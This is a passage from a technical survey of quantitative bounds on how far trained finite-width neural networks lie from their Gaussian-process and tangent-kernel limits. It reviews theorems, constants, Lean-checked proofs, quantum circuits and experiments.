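- ‖θ_t − θ_t^lin‖ ≤ 180 L σ_max² ‖r_0‖²/σ_min⁵

where θ_t^lin are the parameters of the linearised network. (The theorem also gives an alternative bound on ‖θ_t − θ_t^lin‖, which does not vanish as L goes to zero.) On test data, the root-mean-square gap between the two networks is at most

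(4L_test/σ_min² + 180 D L σ_max²/σ_min⁵) ‖r_0‖²

where D is the size of the initial gradient over the test distribution and L_test is its Lipschitz constant.

While the parameters are within σ_min/(2L) of their initial values, the smallest singular value of J is at least σ_min/2. The error ‖r_t‖ then falls by at least σ_min/2 for each unit of distance that the parameters move. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the parameters move a total distance of at most 2‖r_0‖/σ_min. The condition makes this bound smaller than σ_min/(2L), so the parameters stay within σ_min/(2L) of their initial values throughout training.

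This theorem is deterministic, and all its constants are explicit. In the example with one training point, suppose Θ̂_0 = 2, ‖r_0‖ = 1, the gradient at the test point has length √2, and both Lipschitz constants are 1/√n. The condition then holds for every width n above 4, and the gap at the test point is at most 92/√n. This bound falls below 0.1 only at widths above about 846,000.

Bartlett and colleagues apply their theorem to a network with one hidden layer in which gradient flow trains only the first-layer weights and the output weights stay fixed at 1 or −1. For Gaussian inputs and the usual 1/√n scaling, their bound on the gap vanishes with high probability when n is much larger than N⁵/d⁴. With N = 1,000 training inputs in d = 100 dimensions, N⁵/d⁴ is 10 million. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect this condition to be tight, but it gives the dependence on the training set explicitly,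 whereas in the theorem of Mosig García and colleagues that dependence is contained in a_1 and λ_min.

Training both layers with Gaussian output weights makes L larger by a factor of order √(ln n), the same factor that Lee and colleagues omit from their gradient bound. Squaring this factor gives the ln n in the theorem.

### Good draws and bad draws

Mosig García and colleagues call a draw good if it meets three requirements:

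- the mean square of the output weights is at most 5;
- no output weight exceeds √(r ln n) in absolute value;
- Θ̂_0 is within λ_min/2 of Θ.

On good draws, the adapted theorem applies and gives the ln n term, which does not depend on time. The probability of a bad draw is at most

e^(−n) + n^(1−r/2) + ĉ/(λ_min √n)^p

where p can be any positive integer and the constant ĉ does not depend on n, d or t. The last part comes from Markov's inequality and a bound on the p-th moment of Θ̂_0 − Θ. Setting p = r produces the factor 1/λ_min^r in the theorem.

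On bad draws the network may be far from its linearisation, so the proof uses a cruder bound on the gap. It sorts the draws with large output weights into shells γ = 1, 2, 3, …, with larger weights in each successive shell. The crude bound grows like a power of γ, while the probability of a shell falls exponentially in γ, so the sum over all shells of the bound times the probability is finite.

The factor t⁸ comes from this crude bound. Without a lower limit on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, the training error might hardly decay, so the proof can use only the fact that it never increases. The powers of t then build up as follows:

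1. The output weights move at a bounded speed, so by time t they may have moved a distance of order t.
2. A unit's incoming weights move at a speed proportional to its output weight, so they may have moved a distance of order t².
3. The gradients may have grown to order t. The change in the kernel is at most a multiple of the gradients' size times the distance moved, which is of order t³.
4. Integrating this change over time gives a gap of order t⁴ between the network and its linearisation on the training inputs, and squaring the gap gives t⁸.

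### The time term missing from the theorem

The other half of the proof compares the linearised network with the Gaussian process. It uses an order 1/√n bound on the initial-output error, moment bounds on Θ̂_0 − Θ, and Grönwall's inequality. Proposition 3.7 in the paper states the result:

- at the training inputs, W2² ≤ C/n at all times;
- at a test input, W2² ≤ C′(1 + t²)/n.

The factor 1 + t² does not appear in the main theorem. The proof of the theorem adds the two halves and then drops the 1/n part because it is smaller than ln n/n. That is correct at a fixed time, but not if t grows with the width. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the bound that the two halves actually give is

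W2² ≤ 2r [ a_1 ln n/(λ_min³ n d) + a_2 d (1 + t⁸)/(λ_min^r n^(r/4)) ] + 2C′(1 + t²)/n

Mosig García and colleagues remark that t can grow like any power of n, because a large enough r makes the t⁸ term negligible. But r has no effect on C′(1 + t²)/n. The combined bound therefore tends to zero only if t grows more slowly than √n. (The paper's acknowledgements credit Lucia Celli and Luis Maia with finding a problem in the proof of this proposition, so the main theorem may simply not reflect a later correction.)

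This matters for data on which training is slow. Reducing the error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, to 1% of its initial value takes a time t of about 4.6/λ_min. If λ_min = 0.001, t is about 4,600, and t²/n falls below 1 only when the width n exceeds about 21 million.

The t² seems to come from the method of proof. At a test input, the proof shows that the gap grows at a rate of at most order 1/√n, then multiplies that bound by t. On good draws the training errors decay exponentially, so the gap stops growing. The weights Â_t(x) and A_t(x) then differ by at most the kernel error times a constant that does not depend on t. The bound has to grow with t only on the bad draws.

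### Exponents that the proof supports

Two exponents in the theorem are better than its proof justifies. In adapting Theorem 5.1, Mosig García and colleagues bound an integral from 0 to t by the largest value of the integrand but omit the factor of t. Restoring it adds a factor of 1/λ_min to the bound on the gap, and so a factor of 1/λ_min² to the bound on its square. The ln n term then contains 1/λ_min⁵ instead of 1/λ_min³, matching the σ_min⁵ in the original theorem. For λ_min = 0.1, 1/λ_min⁵ is 100,000, while 1/λ_min³ is 1,000.

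The other exponent is r/4. At r = 5, bad draws with a large output weight have probability of order n^(−3/2), and the crude bound on their squared gap is of order n². The product is of order √n, which is too large to give the stated n^(−5/4). These estimates give n^(−r/4) only for r ≥ 12. Since r is free, choosing r = 12 keeps the rate of ln n/n at fixed times.

The proof also bounds the initial training error on good draws by √5 B + ‖Y‖, but this bound does not follow from the three requirements, which guarantee only that each initial output is at most √(5n) B. One can also require the initial outputs to be at most of order √(ln n). This extra requirement fails with very small probability, because the outputs are Gaussian once the hidden layer is fixed. Adding it changes the width condition by a logarithmic factor but leaves the rate unchanged, because the fourth moment of the training error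 stays bounded.

### How large the terms are

Suppose that a_1, a_2, C′, λ_min and d are all 1, and that t = 10, by which time training is practically complete. Leaving out the factor of 2 in the combined bound, its terms are as follows:

| Width n | ln n term, r = 5 | (1 + t²)/n | t⁸ term, r = 5 | t⁸ term, r = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 89,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.010 | 5,000 | 0.0012 |
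| 1 million | 0.00007 | 0.0001 | 16 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 million | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

With r = 5, the ratio t⁸/n^(5/4) falls to 1 at a width of 2.5 million, but the whole term is r times this ratio, so it is still 5. The term falls below 1 at a width of 9.1 million and below 0.01, which corresponds to a W2 distance of 0.1, at 360 million.

Choosing r = 12 appears to solve the problem only because a_2 is held at 1. The constant depends on high moments of the kernel, which contains squares of Gaussian weights. The paper's bound on the kernel's r-th moment includes the 2r-th moment of a standard Gaussian, which is 945 for r = 5 and about 3 × 10¹¹ for r = 12.

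The constant a_1 is also unlikely to be close to 1. The theorem does not give its value, but the proof gives a formula for a constant c such that a_1 is at least c². If ‖X‖ = 1, the activation is bounded by 1 and the labels are zero, then c is at least 2,700, so a_1 is more than 7 million. If, in addition, r = 5 and λ_min = d = 1, the ln n term falls below 1 only at widths above about 750 million. We cannot estimate a_2 in the same way because it depends on untracked constants in Trevisan's bound for untrained networks, so the theorem gives a rate of convergence but not yet a numerical error at any width.

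### A better dependence on time

A short argument that Mosig García and colleagues do not use shows that t⁸ is not sharp. They leave the question open and suggest that t⁸ might mark the point at which training on bad draws drifts into feature learning.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters. It starts at ½‖r_0‖² and cannot become negative, so the integral of the squared speed is at most ½‖r_0‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

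‖θ_t − θ_0‖ ≤ ‖r_0‖ √(t/2)

This holds for every draw, without any condition on the kernel. Because φ is bounded by B, the output at any input is at most B times the norm of the vector of output weights, so the squared output grows at most in proportion to t. The same inequality holds for the parameters of the linearised network, whose squared output also grows at most in proportion to t.

So a factor of order t can replace t⁸ in the bound for bad draws. Combining this with the time-independent bounds on good draws gives a total W2² of order ln n/n + t/n^q for any fixed q, with constants that depend on q. The bound therefore still goes to zero as n grows if training time grows like any fixed power of n, as the paper's remark states. At a fixed width the bound still grows with t, so it does not cover the limit of infinite training time.

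The bound is better at the training inputs. The training error never exceeds its initial value, so the contribution from bad draws does not grow with time, and a bound of order ln n/n holds at all times.

### The experiments

Mosig García and colleagues report two experiments, both with sigmoid networks and one-dimensional inputs. In one, they trained 100 networks of width 700 and 100 of width 1,000 on two points with noisy labels from a sine function. Each network trained for 20,000 steps, up to t ≈ 28.6 at width 700 and t = 140 at width 1,000. They then plotted the trained functions at 200 test points between −10 and 10, with the mean of G_t and a 95% band.

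The plots show the Gaussian process approximating the trained networks, but they do not measure a distance, and because the training times differ, they do not isolate the effect of width. They do suggest how loose the theorem's bound is for long training. At width 1,000 and t = 140, the t⁸ term is about 10¹⁴ with r = 5 and all constants set to 1.

The other experiment measures the W2 distance directly. For each of several widths from 2 to 256, they trained 10,000 networks on a single point for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so that t = 10. They compared the outputs with 10,000 samples from G_t and fitted a power law to the distances, which fell as the width increased. With the same choices, the t⁸ term in the theorem is about 490,000 at width 256.

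A measured distance of this kind includes sampling noise, since even two sets of samples from the same distribution are some distance apart. Mosig García and colleagues use a general result that bounds the noise in W2² by a constant divided by the square root of the number of samples, which is 0.01 here if the constant is 1. They conclude that the measurements are meaningful up to a width of about 650, where ln n/n falls to about 0.01.

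This limit may be too high, because ln n/n is an upper bound and the true distance may be much smaller. If W2² fell like 1/n², as it does for untrained networks, it would equal 0.01 at a width of 10. The noise in W2² is also smaller than its bound, since for nearly Gaussian outputs in one dimension it is closer to one over the number of samples. Together, these changes would move the limit to a width of around 100, still within the range of the experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that the distance shrinks with width, but weaker evidence about the rate.

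### Limits of the result

The theorem requires a bounded activation with a bounded, Lipschitz derivative. Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold without this condition and mention supporting numerical experiments with ReLU networks. The improved time bound above also assumes that φ is bounded, so unbounded activations would need a different estimate for bad draws.

The theorem covers one test input at a time, and its constants depend on that input. Extending it to a finite list of test inputs looks straightforward, because the network and its linearisation share the same initial parameters at every input and the bounds for untrained networks already apply to several inputs jointly. Bounding the error over a whole region of inputs would need stronger tools. Mosig García and colleagues suggest that functional bounds like those of Favaro, Hanin and colleagues might work if extended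 to trained networks.

No version of the bound is uniform in time at a test input. For a different kind of model, *Quantitative convergence of trained quantum neural networks to a Gaussian process* (2024) proves a W1 bound that holds at all times, including the limit t → ∞.

The ln n/n rate may not be the best possible. For untrained networks, Trevisan proved that W2² falls like 1/n² when the limiting covariance is invertible. Mosig García and colleagues take this as a sign that a better estimate of the linearisation error should exist. But a better estimate of that error alone would improve the rate only to 1/n, because their bound for the linearised network is of order 1/n. Improving on 1/n would require showing that fluctuations of Θ̂_0 above and below Θ mostly cancel in the distribution of the trained output, as fluctuations of K̂ do before training. The argument for untrained networks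 does not carry over directly, because Θ̂_0 depends on the output weights, so fixing the hidden layer no longer makes the trained output Gaussian.

Mosig García and colleagues expect the comparison between the linearised network and the Gaussian process to extend easily to deeper networks, using the layer-by-layer formulas for the kernels. The comparison between the network and its linearisation would need a new proof, because the estimates for both good and bad draws rely on explicit formulas for the gradients of a network with one hidden layer.

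## Bounds that cover part of the problem for other trained networks

The theorem of Mosig García and colleagues bounds the distance to the Gaussian process itself, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Results for deeper networks and other models usually bound something simpler. Many cover networks whose initial output is zero or very small, so that the infinite-width limit is a single function instead of a Gaussian process.

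### Comparing a trained network with a kernel method

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved an early result of this type in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. They multiply the output of a deep ReLU network by a small constant c and train the network with gradient flow until it fits the data. If c is small enough and the width exceeds an unspecified polynomial in 1/c, N, 1/λ_min and the depth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained network's scaled output at a given test input is within ε of the kernel regression prediction A_∞(x)Y.

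Multiplying the output by c multiplies Θ by c². This factor cancels in A_∞(x), so the mean of the limiting process does not change. But the initial output is also multiplied by c, so the limiting variance becomes c²V_∞. In the example with one training point, c = 0.1 reduces the standard deviation at the test point from 0.81 to 0.081. The theorem's ε includes this remaining randomness, and the theorem does not establish whether it is Gaussian. A small c also makes training less lazy. By the earlier calculation for output scale, c = 0.1 requires a network 100 times wider to keep the kernel equally stable.

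*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with an explicit rate in the width. The networks have L hidden layers of n units and an activation whose values and first two derivatives are bounded, such as tanh. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Gradient descent trains the hidden layers on the average squared error, while the output weights stay fixed. As in Zhu's theorem, the units of the last hidden layer come in cancelling pairs, so the initial output is zero.

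Let τ be the learning rate times the number of steps. The theorem compares the network with gradient descent in function space, using the deterministic limit of the network's tangent kernel. With high probability over the initial weights and the training sample, the squared gap, averaged over the distribution of inputs, is at most of order

C^L d τ⁴ (log n)²/n

where C depends only on the activation. The gap itself therefore falls like n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm. Training for twice as long requires a network 16 times wider for the same bound, and the bound grows exponentially with depth.

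Unlike the theorem of Lee and colleagues, this one does not involve λ_min. Lee and colleagues need λ_min > 0 so that the error decays fast enough for the parameters to stop moving. Zhou and colleagues show only that the loss falls at every step and that the squared distance the parameters have moved is at most 4τ. The parameters may keep moving, so the bound grows with τ. The proof adds three squared gaps, which have the following orders if we leave out the factor C^L:

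- between the network and its first-order expansion at the same parameters, τ³/n;
- between that expansion and gradient descent with the network's own initial kernel, τ⁴/n;
- between gradient descent with the initial kernel and with its limit, dτ⁴(log n)²/n.

The last estimate uses the fact that the initial kernel is within order √(d/n) log n of its limit at all pairs of inputs on the sphere simultaneously. This result is also useful on its own, because most of the kernel estimates described so far cover only a finite list of inputs.

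The theorem also limits τ to at most N/(C^L log(N/δ)), so it does not cover training to convergence. The loss here is an average over examples, so τ corresponds to t = τ/N in the earlier convention, where the loss is a sum. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, t can be at most 0.087, even if C = 1. In that time, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 falls by only 16%, though the network does learn directions with much larger eigenvalues.

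Early stopping suits the paper's purpose of showing that deep networks can learn from noisy labels as well as kernel methods do. Training this way achieves a minimax-optimal rate, meaning no method has a better worst-case rate over the same class of target functions. In one case the theorem covers, the expected squared error exceeds the smallest possible value by order N^(−1/2), with τ of order √N and a width of order N^(5/2). For 10,000 examples, the width is 10¹⁰ before constants, logarithms and the factor d are included.

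In an experiment with five-dimensional inputs and widths from 64 to 512, the gap between the network and the kernel method was smaller for wider networks. After a short initial period, the gap also shrank during training. The factor τ⁴ is therefore probably far from sharp, at least on problems like this one.

Zhou and colleagues also treat stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. The bound on the squared gap then has τ⁵ in place of τ⁴ and an extra term of order η log T, where T is the number of steps. Greater width does not reduce this term, so the learning rate η must also be small for the bound to be small.

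Pairing the units also makes each pair's contributions to the gradients of the lower layers cancel at initialisation, so only the weights feeding the last hidden layer have nonzero gradients. With two or more hidden layers, the limiting kernel is therefore σ_w² K^(L)(x, x′) E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] in the earlier notation, which is only one layer's contribution to Θ. So the theorem is missing not only the variance of the process in Lee and colleagues' theorem but also its mean μ_t.

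Yang and Li (2026), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space*, also start from zero output. They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a fixed matrix that reweights its hidden units, training both layers with early stopping. They bound the distance between the trained network and the function that generated the labels. The bound does not describe how outputs vary between initialisations.

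### What the computer-checked proof covers

Zhu's theorem for networks with one hidden layer, whose required widths appeared earlier, also assumes zero initial output. It bounds the training error only, so it corresponds to the part of Lee and colleagues' proof that keeps the kernel stable. For tanh networks with inputs of length at most 1, the condition on the kernel's movement works out at roughly

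n > 450,000 N³‖Y‖²/λ⁴

where λ is the same eigenvalue bound as before. Even with a single training input of length 1 and label 1, for which λ is about 0.86, this requires about 830,000 units.

The squared error is guaranteed to decay at least as fast as e^(−λt/2), a quarter of the rate in the infinite-width limit, e^(−2λt). The factor of four comes from the proof, which allows the smallest eigenvalue to halve from the randomness of the initial kernel and to halve again from movement during training.

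Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and hypotheses. Here it checked the concentration of the initial kernel, the equation for the training error and the argument that the parameters stay near their initial values. It also checked that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which informal proofs usually take for granted. The version that Zhu first submitted for review took the bound on how far each unit moves as a hypothesis, but the current version proves it.

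Lean did not check that λ is positive for any particular distribution of initial weights, and the values of λ behind the published widths are numerical estimates. (On paper, the result of Carvalho and colleagues gives λ > 0 for tanh networks with Gaussian weights and zero biases if no two inputs are proportional.)

Zhu also examines how to bound the linearisation error. By Taylor's theorem, the network differs from its first-order expansion by at most

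½ × (largest second derivative) × (distance moved)²

Both factors depend on how one measures distance between parameters. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, they are of order 1/√n and 1, as before, so the error is of order 1/√n.

The sup norm instead measures the largest movement of any single unit's weights, so moving all n units by 1 counts as a distance of 1. If all incoming weights are zero, and every output weight moves by 1 while every incoming weight vector moves by a unit step in the direction of x, the second derivative along this combined movement is 2√n φ′(0)‖x‖, which grows with the width. Zhu combines this with a distance of order 1, obtains an error of order √n, and concludes that a Taylor argument in the sup norm cannot give the expected rate.

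That conclusion is too strong. The distance is of order 1 in the Euclidean norm, but Zhu's own main theorem shows that no single unit moves by more than order 1/√n. Using this bound in the sup norm gives √n × (1/√n)² = 1/√n, the expected rate. The obstruction applies only to a proof that has no better bound on each unit's movement than order 1. (Zhu did the sup-norm calculation by hand, and Lean did not check it.)

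Lean did check the Euclidean version, but only under assumptions about the decay of the error and the size of the output weights. The main theorem should imply these assumptions, but Zhu has not yet combined the two results in Lean because they use different norms. The combined result would still only compare the network with its expansion at the same trained parameters. Comparing the network with a separately trained linearised network would take a further step, and a Gaussian limit would also require a random initial output.

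### Trained quantum neural networks

*Quantitative convergence of trained quantum neural networks to a Gaussian process*, by Melchor Hernandez, Girardi and colleagues, keeps the random initial output and bounds the distance to a Gaussian after training. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025.

A quantum neural network is a circuit of operations on qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Each trainable operation acts on one qubit and depends on one angle. The output f(x) is the sum of one expected measurement result per qubit, each between −1 and 1, divided by a normalising factor. The number of qubits, n, plays the role of the width. The angles start out independent and uniformly distributed, and gradient flow trains them on squared error.

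The theorem concerns the joint distribution of the trained outputs at a finite list of inputs. It compares this distribution with a Gaussian whose mean and covariance have the same form as μ_t and V_t. However, the two kernels in those formulas are the expected kernels of the finite circuit, not infinite-width limits, so the theorem applies to an individual circuit and does not need a sequence of ever larger ones. (In an ordinary network with one hidden layer, the expected kernels equal their limits, so this distinction would not matter.)

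The bound depends on how many measurements each angle can affect and how many angles each measurement depends on. If these numbers and the depth stay fixed, and the normalising factor is √n, the bound is of order n^(−1/4) log n. It holds at every training time, including the limit t → ∞.

It uses a truncated version of W1, which caps the distance ‖X − Y‖ between paired outputs at a chosen limit s. This is weaker than ordinary W1. In the earlier example of a Gaussian output that jumps by n with probability 1/n, the truncated distance is at most s/n, even though the mean stays off by 1 at every width.

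The truncation is one of two reasons the bound is uniform in time. On an exceptional draw, where training may go badly, the outputs add at most s to the average, however long training lasts. Melchor Hernandez and colleagues let the probability of such draws fall like n^(−1/4), so their total contribution vanishes as n grows.

On all other draws, the training error decays exponentially. The proof splits training at a time proportional to log n. Before that time, it bounds how fast the circuit's angles and those of its linearisation can separate. After it, both training errors are so small that neither set of angles can move much further. Adding the two parts gives a bound on the gap that does not depend on t. The proof measures movement in the sup norm, and each angle moves by order 1/√n. Together, these avoid the obstruction in Zhu's calculation.

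Splitting the time this way produces a factor of log n. Lee et al.'s Grönwall argument would probably avoid this factor, because it shows that the gap on the training inputs itself decays.

All the constants are explicit, but they are very large. In the most favourable case, the circuit has a depth of one, the normalising factor is √n, and each angle affects one measurement. Even then, with ten training examples, labels of 1 or −1, and a smallest kernel eigenvalue of 1, the theorem applies only to circuits of more than about 8 million qubits. The truncated distance can never exceed s, so with one test input and s = 1, the bound gives no information until it falls below 1, which requires more than 10³⁸ qubits.

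### Whether the quantum argument applies to ordinary networks

With the truncated distance, the argument also works for ordinary networks with one hidden layer, using existing estimates from Mosig García and colleagues. On good draws, one can couple the trained output with its Gaussian limit so that the typical distance between them is of order √(ln n/n) at all times. Bad draws add at most s times their probability, and that probability falls faster than √(ln n/n). The truncated W1 distance is therefore of order √(ln n/n), uniformly in time, under the same conditions as the theorem of Mosig García and colleagues. This rate is better than the one for quantum circuits.

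For deeper networks, the theorem of Lee et al. gives no rate at which the probability of a bad draw falls as width grows, so the argument proves convergence in the truncated distance without a rate.

Removing the truncation is harder for ordinary networks than for quantum circuits. A quantum circuit with normalising factor √n has an output between −√n and √n whatever its angles, so a bad draw can add at most about √n to the error at any time. If the probability of bad draws fell faster than 1/√n, their contribution to ordinary W1 would vanish. The n^(−1/4) in the published proof is too large, but it comes from using Chebyshev's inequality for the initial outputs, and a sharper inequality would probably suffice.

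An ordinary network has no such limit, even with a bounded activation, because its output weights can grow during training. The energy argument from the previous section allows the output at a test point to grow like √t on bad draws. A time-uniform bound in ordinary W1 or W2 would need better control of those draws.

### Approximating a given network by a mixture of Gaussian processes

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for networks of any width whose weights have a known distribution. It computes a mixture of Gaussian processes that approximates the network's outputs at a finite list of inputs, and returns a bound on the W2 distance between the mixture and the distribution of those outputs. For any ε > 0, some finite mixture brings this distance below ε, so the accuracy depends on the size of the mixture and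 not on the width of the network.

With Gaussian final weights, the outputs follow the mixture of Gaussians described earlier, with one component for each setting of the hidden layers. Adams and colleagues replace this infinite mixture with a finite one. At each layer, they approximate the distribution of the hidden sums by a finite set of points with probabilities, then apply the activation exactly to each point. If the next layer's weights and biases are jointly Gaussian, each point then produces one Gaussian, and these Gaussians form a new mixture. The algorithm bounds the W2 error of each step and combines the bounds.

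For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit has output v tanh(h), where v and h are independent standard Gaussians. The best approximation of h by four points has a root-mean-square error of 0.34. Since tanh has a slope of at most 1 and v has variance 1, replacing h by its approximation changes the output by at most 0.34 in W2. The four points come in pairs ±x, and both points in a pair give the same variance, so the approximate output is a mixture of two mean-zero Gaussians, one with variance 0.18 and weight 0.67 and the other with variance 0.82 and weight 0.33. Using 16 points reduces the bound to 0.10.

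In one example, Adams and colleagues approximate a network with 64 hidden units by a mixture of ten components. They find that fairly small mixtures are usually accurate, but that deeper networks take more computation. Because the error bound is differentiable with respect to the parameters of the weight distribution, they also use it to adjust a network's prior until it resembles a chosen Gaussian process.

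The method covers trained networks, but here training produces a distribution over weights. Variational inference fits an approximate posterior, often a Gaussian, and returns its parameters. The algorithm of Adams and colleagues can take this posterior as its input because it allows the weights to be correlated and to have different distributions.

Gradient descent returns one set of weights, which is a complicated function of the random initial weights. No usable formula is known for the joint distribution of the trained weights at finite width, and training makes the weights in different layers depend on each other.

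Replacing this distribution with a simpler one can remove everything the network has learned. In a tanh network with one hidden layer and no biases, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit leaves the network's function unchanged. The initial distribution and gradient flow both have this symmetry, so every output weight still has mean zero over initialisations after training. Drawing the two layers independently from their trained distributions would therefore give a mean output of zero at every input, whatever the labels. The trained networks fit the labels because each hidden unit's output weight is correlated with its incoming weights.

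Applying the method to gradient descent would therefore require the distribution of each layer's weights given the layers below, or an approximation to it with its own error bound. An alternative is to train many networks and use their outputs as an empirical distribution. Adams and colleagues point out that guarantees for such samples hold only with high probability and depend on assumptions such as low dimension or bounded outputs. A single output at one test input meets the low-dimension assumption, but each sample requires a full training run.

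## Deviations measured and calculated at finite width

Theorems about trained networks require widths far larger than those at which people see good agreement. Zhu's, for example, requires at least 10¹⁵ units. Experiments and approximate calculations give more realistic figures, but only for particular networks, and they differ in what they measure. Many compare a trained network with its linearisation or track its tangent kernel, but few examine the distribution of trained outputs over many initialisations, which the 2019 theorem describes.

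### One hundred trained networks

In their most direct test, Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, σ_w² = 1.5 and no biases, on 128 examples with a learning rate of 0.5. They recorded the outputs along the straight line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean of the outputs and the band of two standard deviations matched the predictions from μ_t and V_t well throughout training. At the end of training, the mean and band differed noticeably from those of the Bayesian posterior under K, so the experiment could distinguish the two processes.

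The experiment could easily miss a variance that was 10% or even 20% too large, because a variance estimated from 100 Gaussian samples has a relative standard error of √(2/99), or about 14%. The same 100 networks supply the estimates at every point on the line and at every training time. Sampling errors at neighbouring points are therefore correlated, and a good match along the whole curve is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

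The mean and variance also don't describe the shape of the distribution. Excess kurtosis, one measure of shape, compares the fourth moment with that of a Gaussian of the same variance and is zero for a Gaussian. For an untrained ReLU network of this depth and width, with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, it is 3((1 + 5/n)³ − 1), about 0.0055. With 100 sampled networks, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.5, and reducing it to 0.0055 would take about 800,000 networks. An experiment of this size could not detect the deviation unless training makes the tails much heavier. The W2 experiment of Mosig García and colleagues compares whole distributions, but only for one hidden layer and one training point.

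### How fast the kernel's movement shrinks

Lee and colleagues prove that training changes the tangent kernel by at most order 1/√n, but the change they measured was closer to 1/n. In the experiment on handwritten digits described earlier, they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 2¹⁷ steps and recorded the kernel's relative change, ‖Θ̂_T − Θ̂_0‖/‖Θ̂_0‖, at the final step T. They repeated the measurement with tanh networks of the same depth, and with ReLU networks of one hidden layer trained for 2¹⁶ steps on photographs.

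The two-layer linear network of Lewkowycz and colleagues shows where the faster rate comes from. With f = u·v/√n, one training input of 1 and a label y, gradient flow keeps λ² − 4f²/n constant, where λ is the kernel, as in the earlier calculation for output scale. Over the whole of training,

λ_∞² = λ_0² + 4(y² − f_0²)/n

Since λ_0 is close to 2, the kernel changes by about (y² − f_0²)/n. The gradient vector changes by order 1/√n, as the proof allows, but almost at right angles to its own direction, so its squared length, which is the kernel, changes much less.

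In this model λ_0 has a standard deviation of 2/√n. At a width of 10,000, the kernel typically starts about 0.02 away from its limit. If the output starts at zero and the label is 1, training then moves the kernel by only about 0.0001.

Relative to their initial size, the input and output weights changed by order 1/√n and the weights between hidden layers by order 1/n, as the proof suggests.

St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reports a similar pattern in the hidden units. As the width n grows, the change in any single unit's activation vanishes, but the Euclidean norm of the vector of all the changes does not. St-Arnaud presents this as a challenge to the view that hidden activations stay fixed in the infinite-width limit. The result seems consistent with the theorem, though, because a vector of n changes of size 1/√n has a norm of order 1.

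### Networks compared with their linearisations

Most experiments in the 2019 paper compare a single network with its own linearisation. In one, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 photographs. The linearised equations closely predicted its loss, outputs and even individual weights.

Besides the size of the training set, they varied the architecture and depth. With σ_w² = 2 and 128 training examples, they tried fully connected networks of depth 1 to 16, convolutional networks of depth 1 to 32, and residual networks of depth 10 and 16. Overall, the final gap again shrank as the networks widened.

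The most ambitious comparison used a wide residual network, an image classifier with convolutions, batch normalisation and connections that skip layers. Lee and colleagues gave every layer 1,024 channels, the convolutional counterpart of hidden units, and trained the network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with squared error, momentum and batches of eight. They trained the linearised version in the same way, and its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of the real network. So the linear description can hold for an architecture, an optimiser and a dataset well outside what the proof covers, at least at this width.

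These experiments do not test whether the outputs are Gaussian. They measure the linearisation error from the earlier decomposition, but not the kernel error or the initial-output error. For example, if a network has one hidden unit and only its output weight is trainable, it equals its linearisation exactly, but its initial output is a product of two random numbers and is far from Gaussian.

### A hierarchy of kernel equations

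To calculate the movement of the kernel, one can differentiate it with respect to training time. The result involves a new function of three inputs, whose own derivative involves a function of four inputs, and so on. Write O_1 = f and O_2 = Θ̂, and define

O_{s+1}(x_1, …, x_s, x′) = ∇O_s(x_1, …, x_s)·∇f(x′)

Under gradient flow on the summed squared error, each function then obeys

dO_s/dt = −η Σ_i O_{s+1}(…, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i)

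Huang and Yau (2019) call this system the neural tangent hierarchy in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. It is exact at every width but never closes, because each equation depends on the next function. The system is still useful because the later functions are small. Up to logarithmic factors, O_3 and O_4 start at order 1/n, and O_5 and O_6 at order 1/n². Holding O_4 at its initial value closes the system, and at a fixed training time the resulting error in the outputs is of order 1/n².

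This also proves the 1/n rate that Lee et al. had only observed. The proof requires an activation with many bounded derivatives, such as tanh, and training inputs that are linearly independent in any small group. It covers training times up to a limit that grows a little more slowly than √n.

Huang and Yau bound the kernel's rate of change by order (1 + t)/n, again up to logarithms. Integrating this bound over time gives a total change of order t²/n, which improves on 1/√n only while t is below about n^(1/4). This estimate ignores the decay of the training error. If the error falls exponentially, the integrals converge and the total change stays of order 1/n up to the time limit.

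The equations are expensive to solve. With 128 training examples, O_4 has 128⁴ values, or about 268 million before one allows for symmetry.

### Counting powers of the width

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, independently derived the same hierarchy. They also found a way to determine the power of n in an average without calculating the average. They use Feynman diagrams, a tool from physics for keeping track of the terms in Gaussian integrals.

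The fourth moment of f = u·v/√n shows how the counting works. E[f⁴] is an average of products of four entries of u and four entries of v. For Gaussian variables, such an average is a sum over all the ways of pairing the factors. There are three ways to pair the u's and three to pair the v's, which gives nine diagrams.

In three of the diagrams the two pairings match. Two indices can then each take n values, and with the factor 1/n² from the definition of f, each of these diagrams contributes 1. In the other six, all the indices must be equal, so each contributes n/n² = 1/n. The total is

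E[f⁴] = 3 + 6/n

The 3 is the value for a Gaussian of variance 1. The six connected diagrams supply the deviation from it.

For averages that also contain derivatives of f, Dyer and Gur-Ari group the factors that share a derivative. If m factors form a groups of even size and b groups of odd size, the average is at most of order n^(a + b/2 − m/2). The four factors in the kernel's mean rate of change are a second derivative, two gradients and an output. The second derivative shares a derivative with each gradient, so these three form one odd group, and the output alone forms another. The power is therefore 0 + 2/2 − 4/2 = −1.

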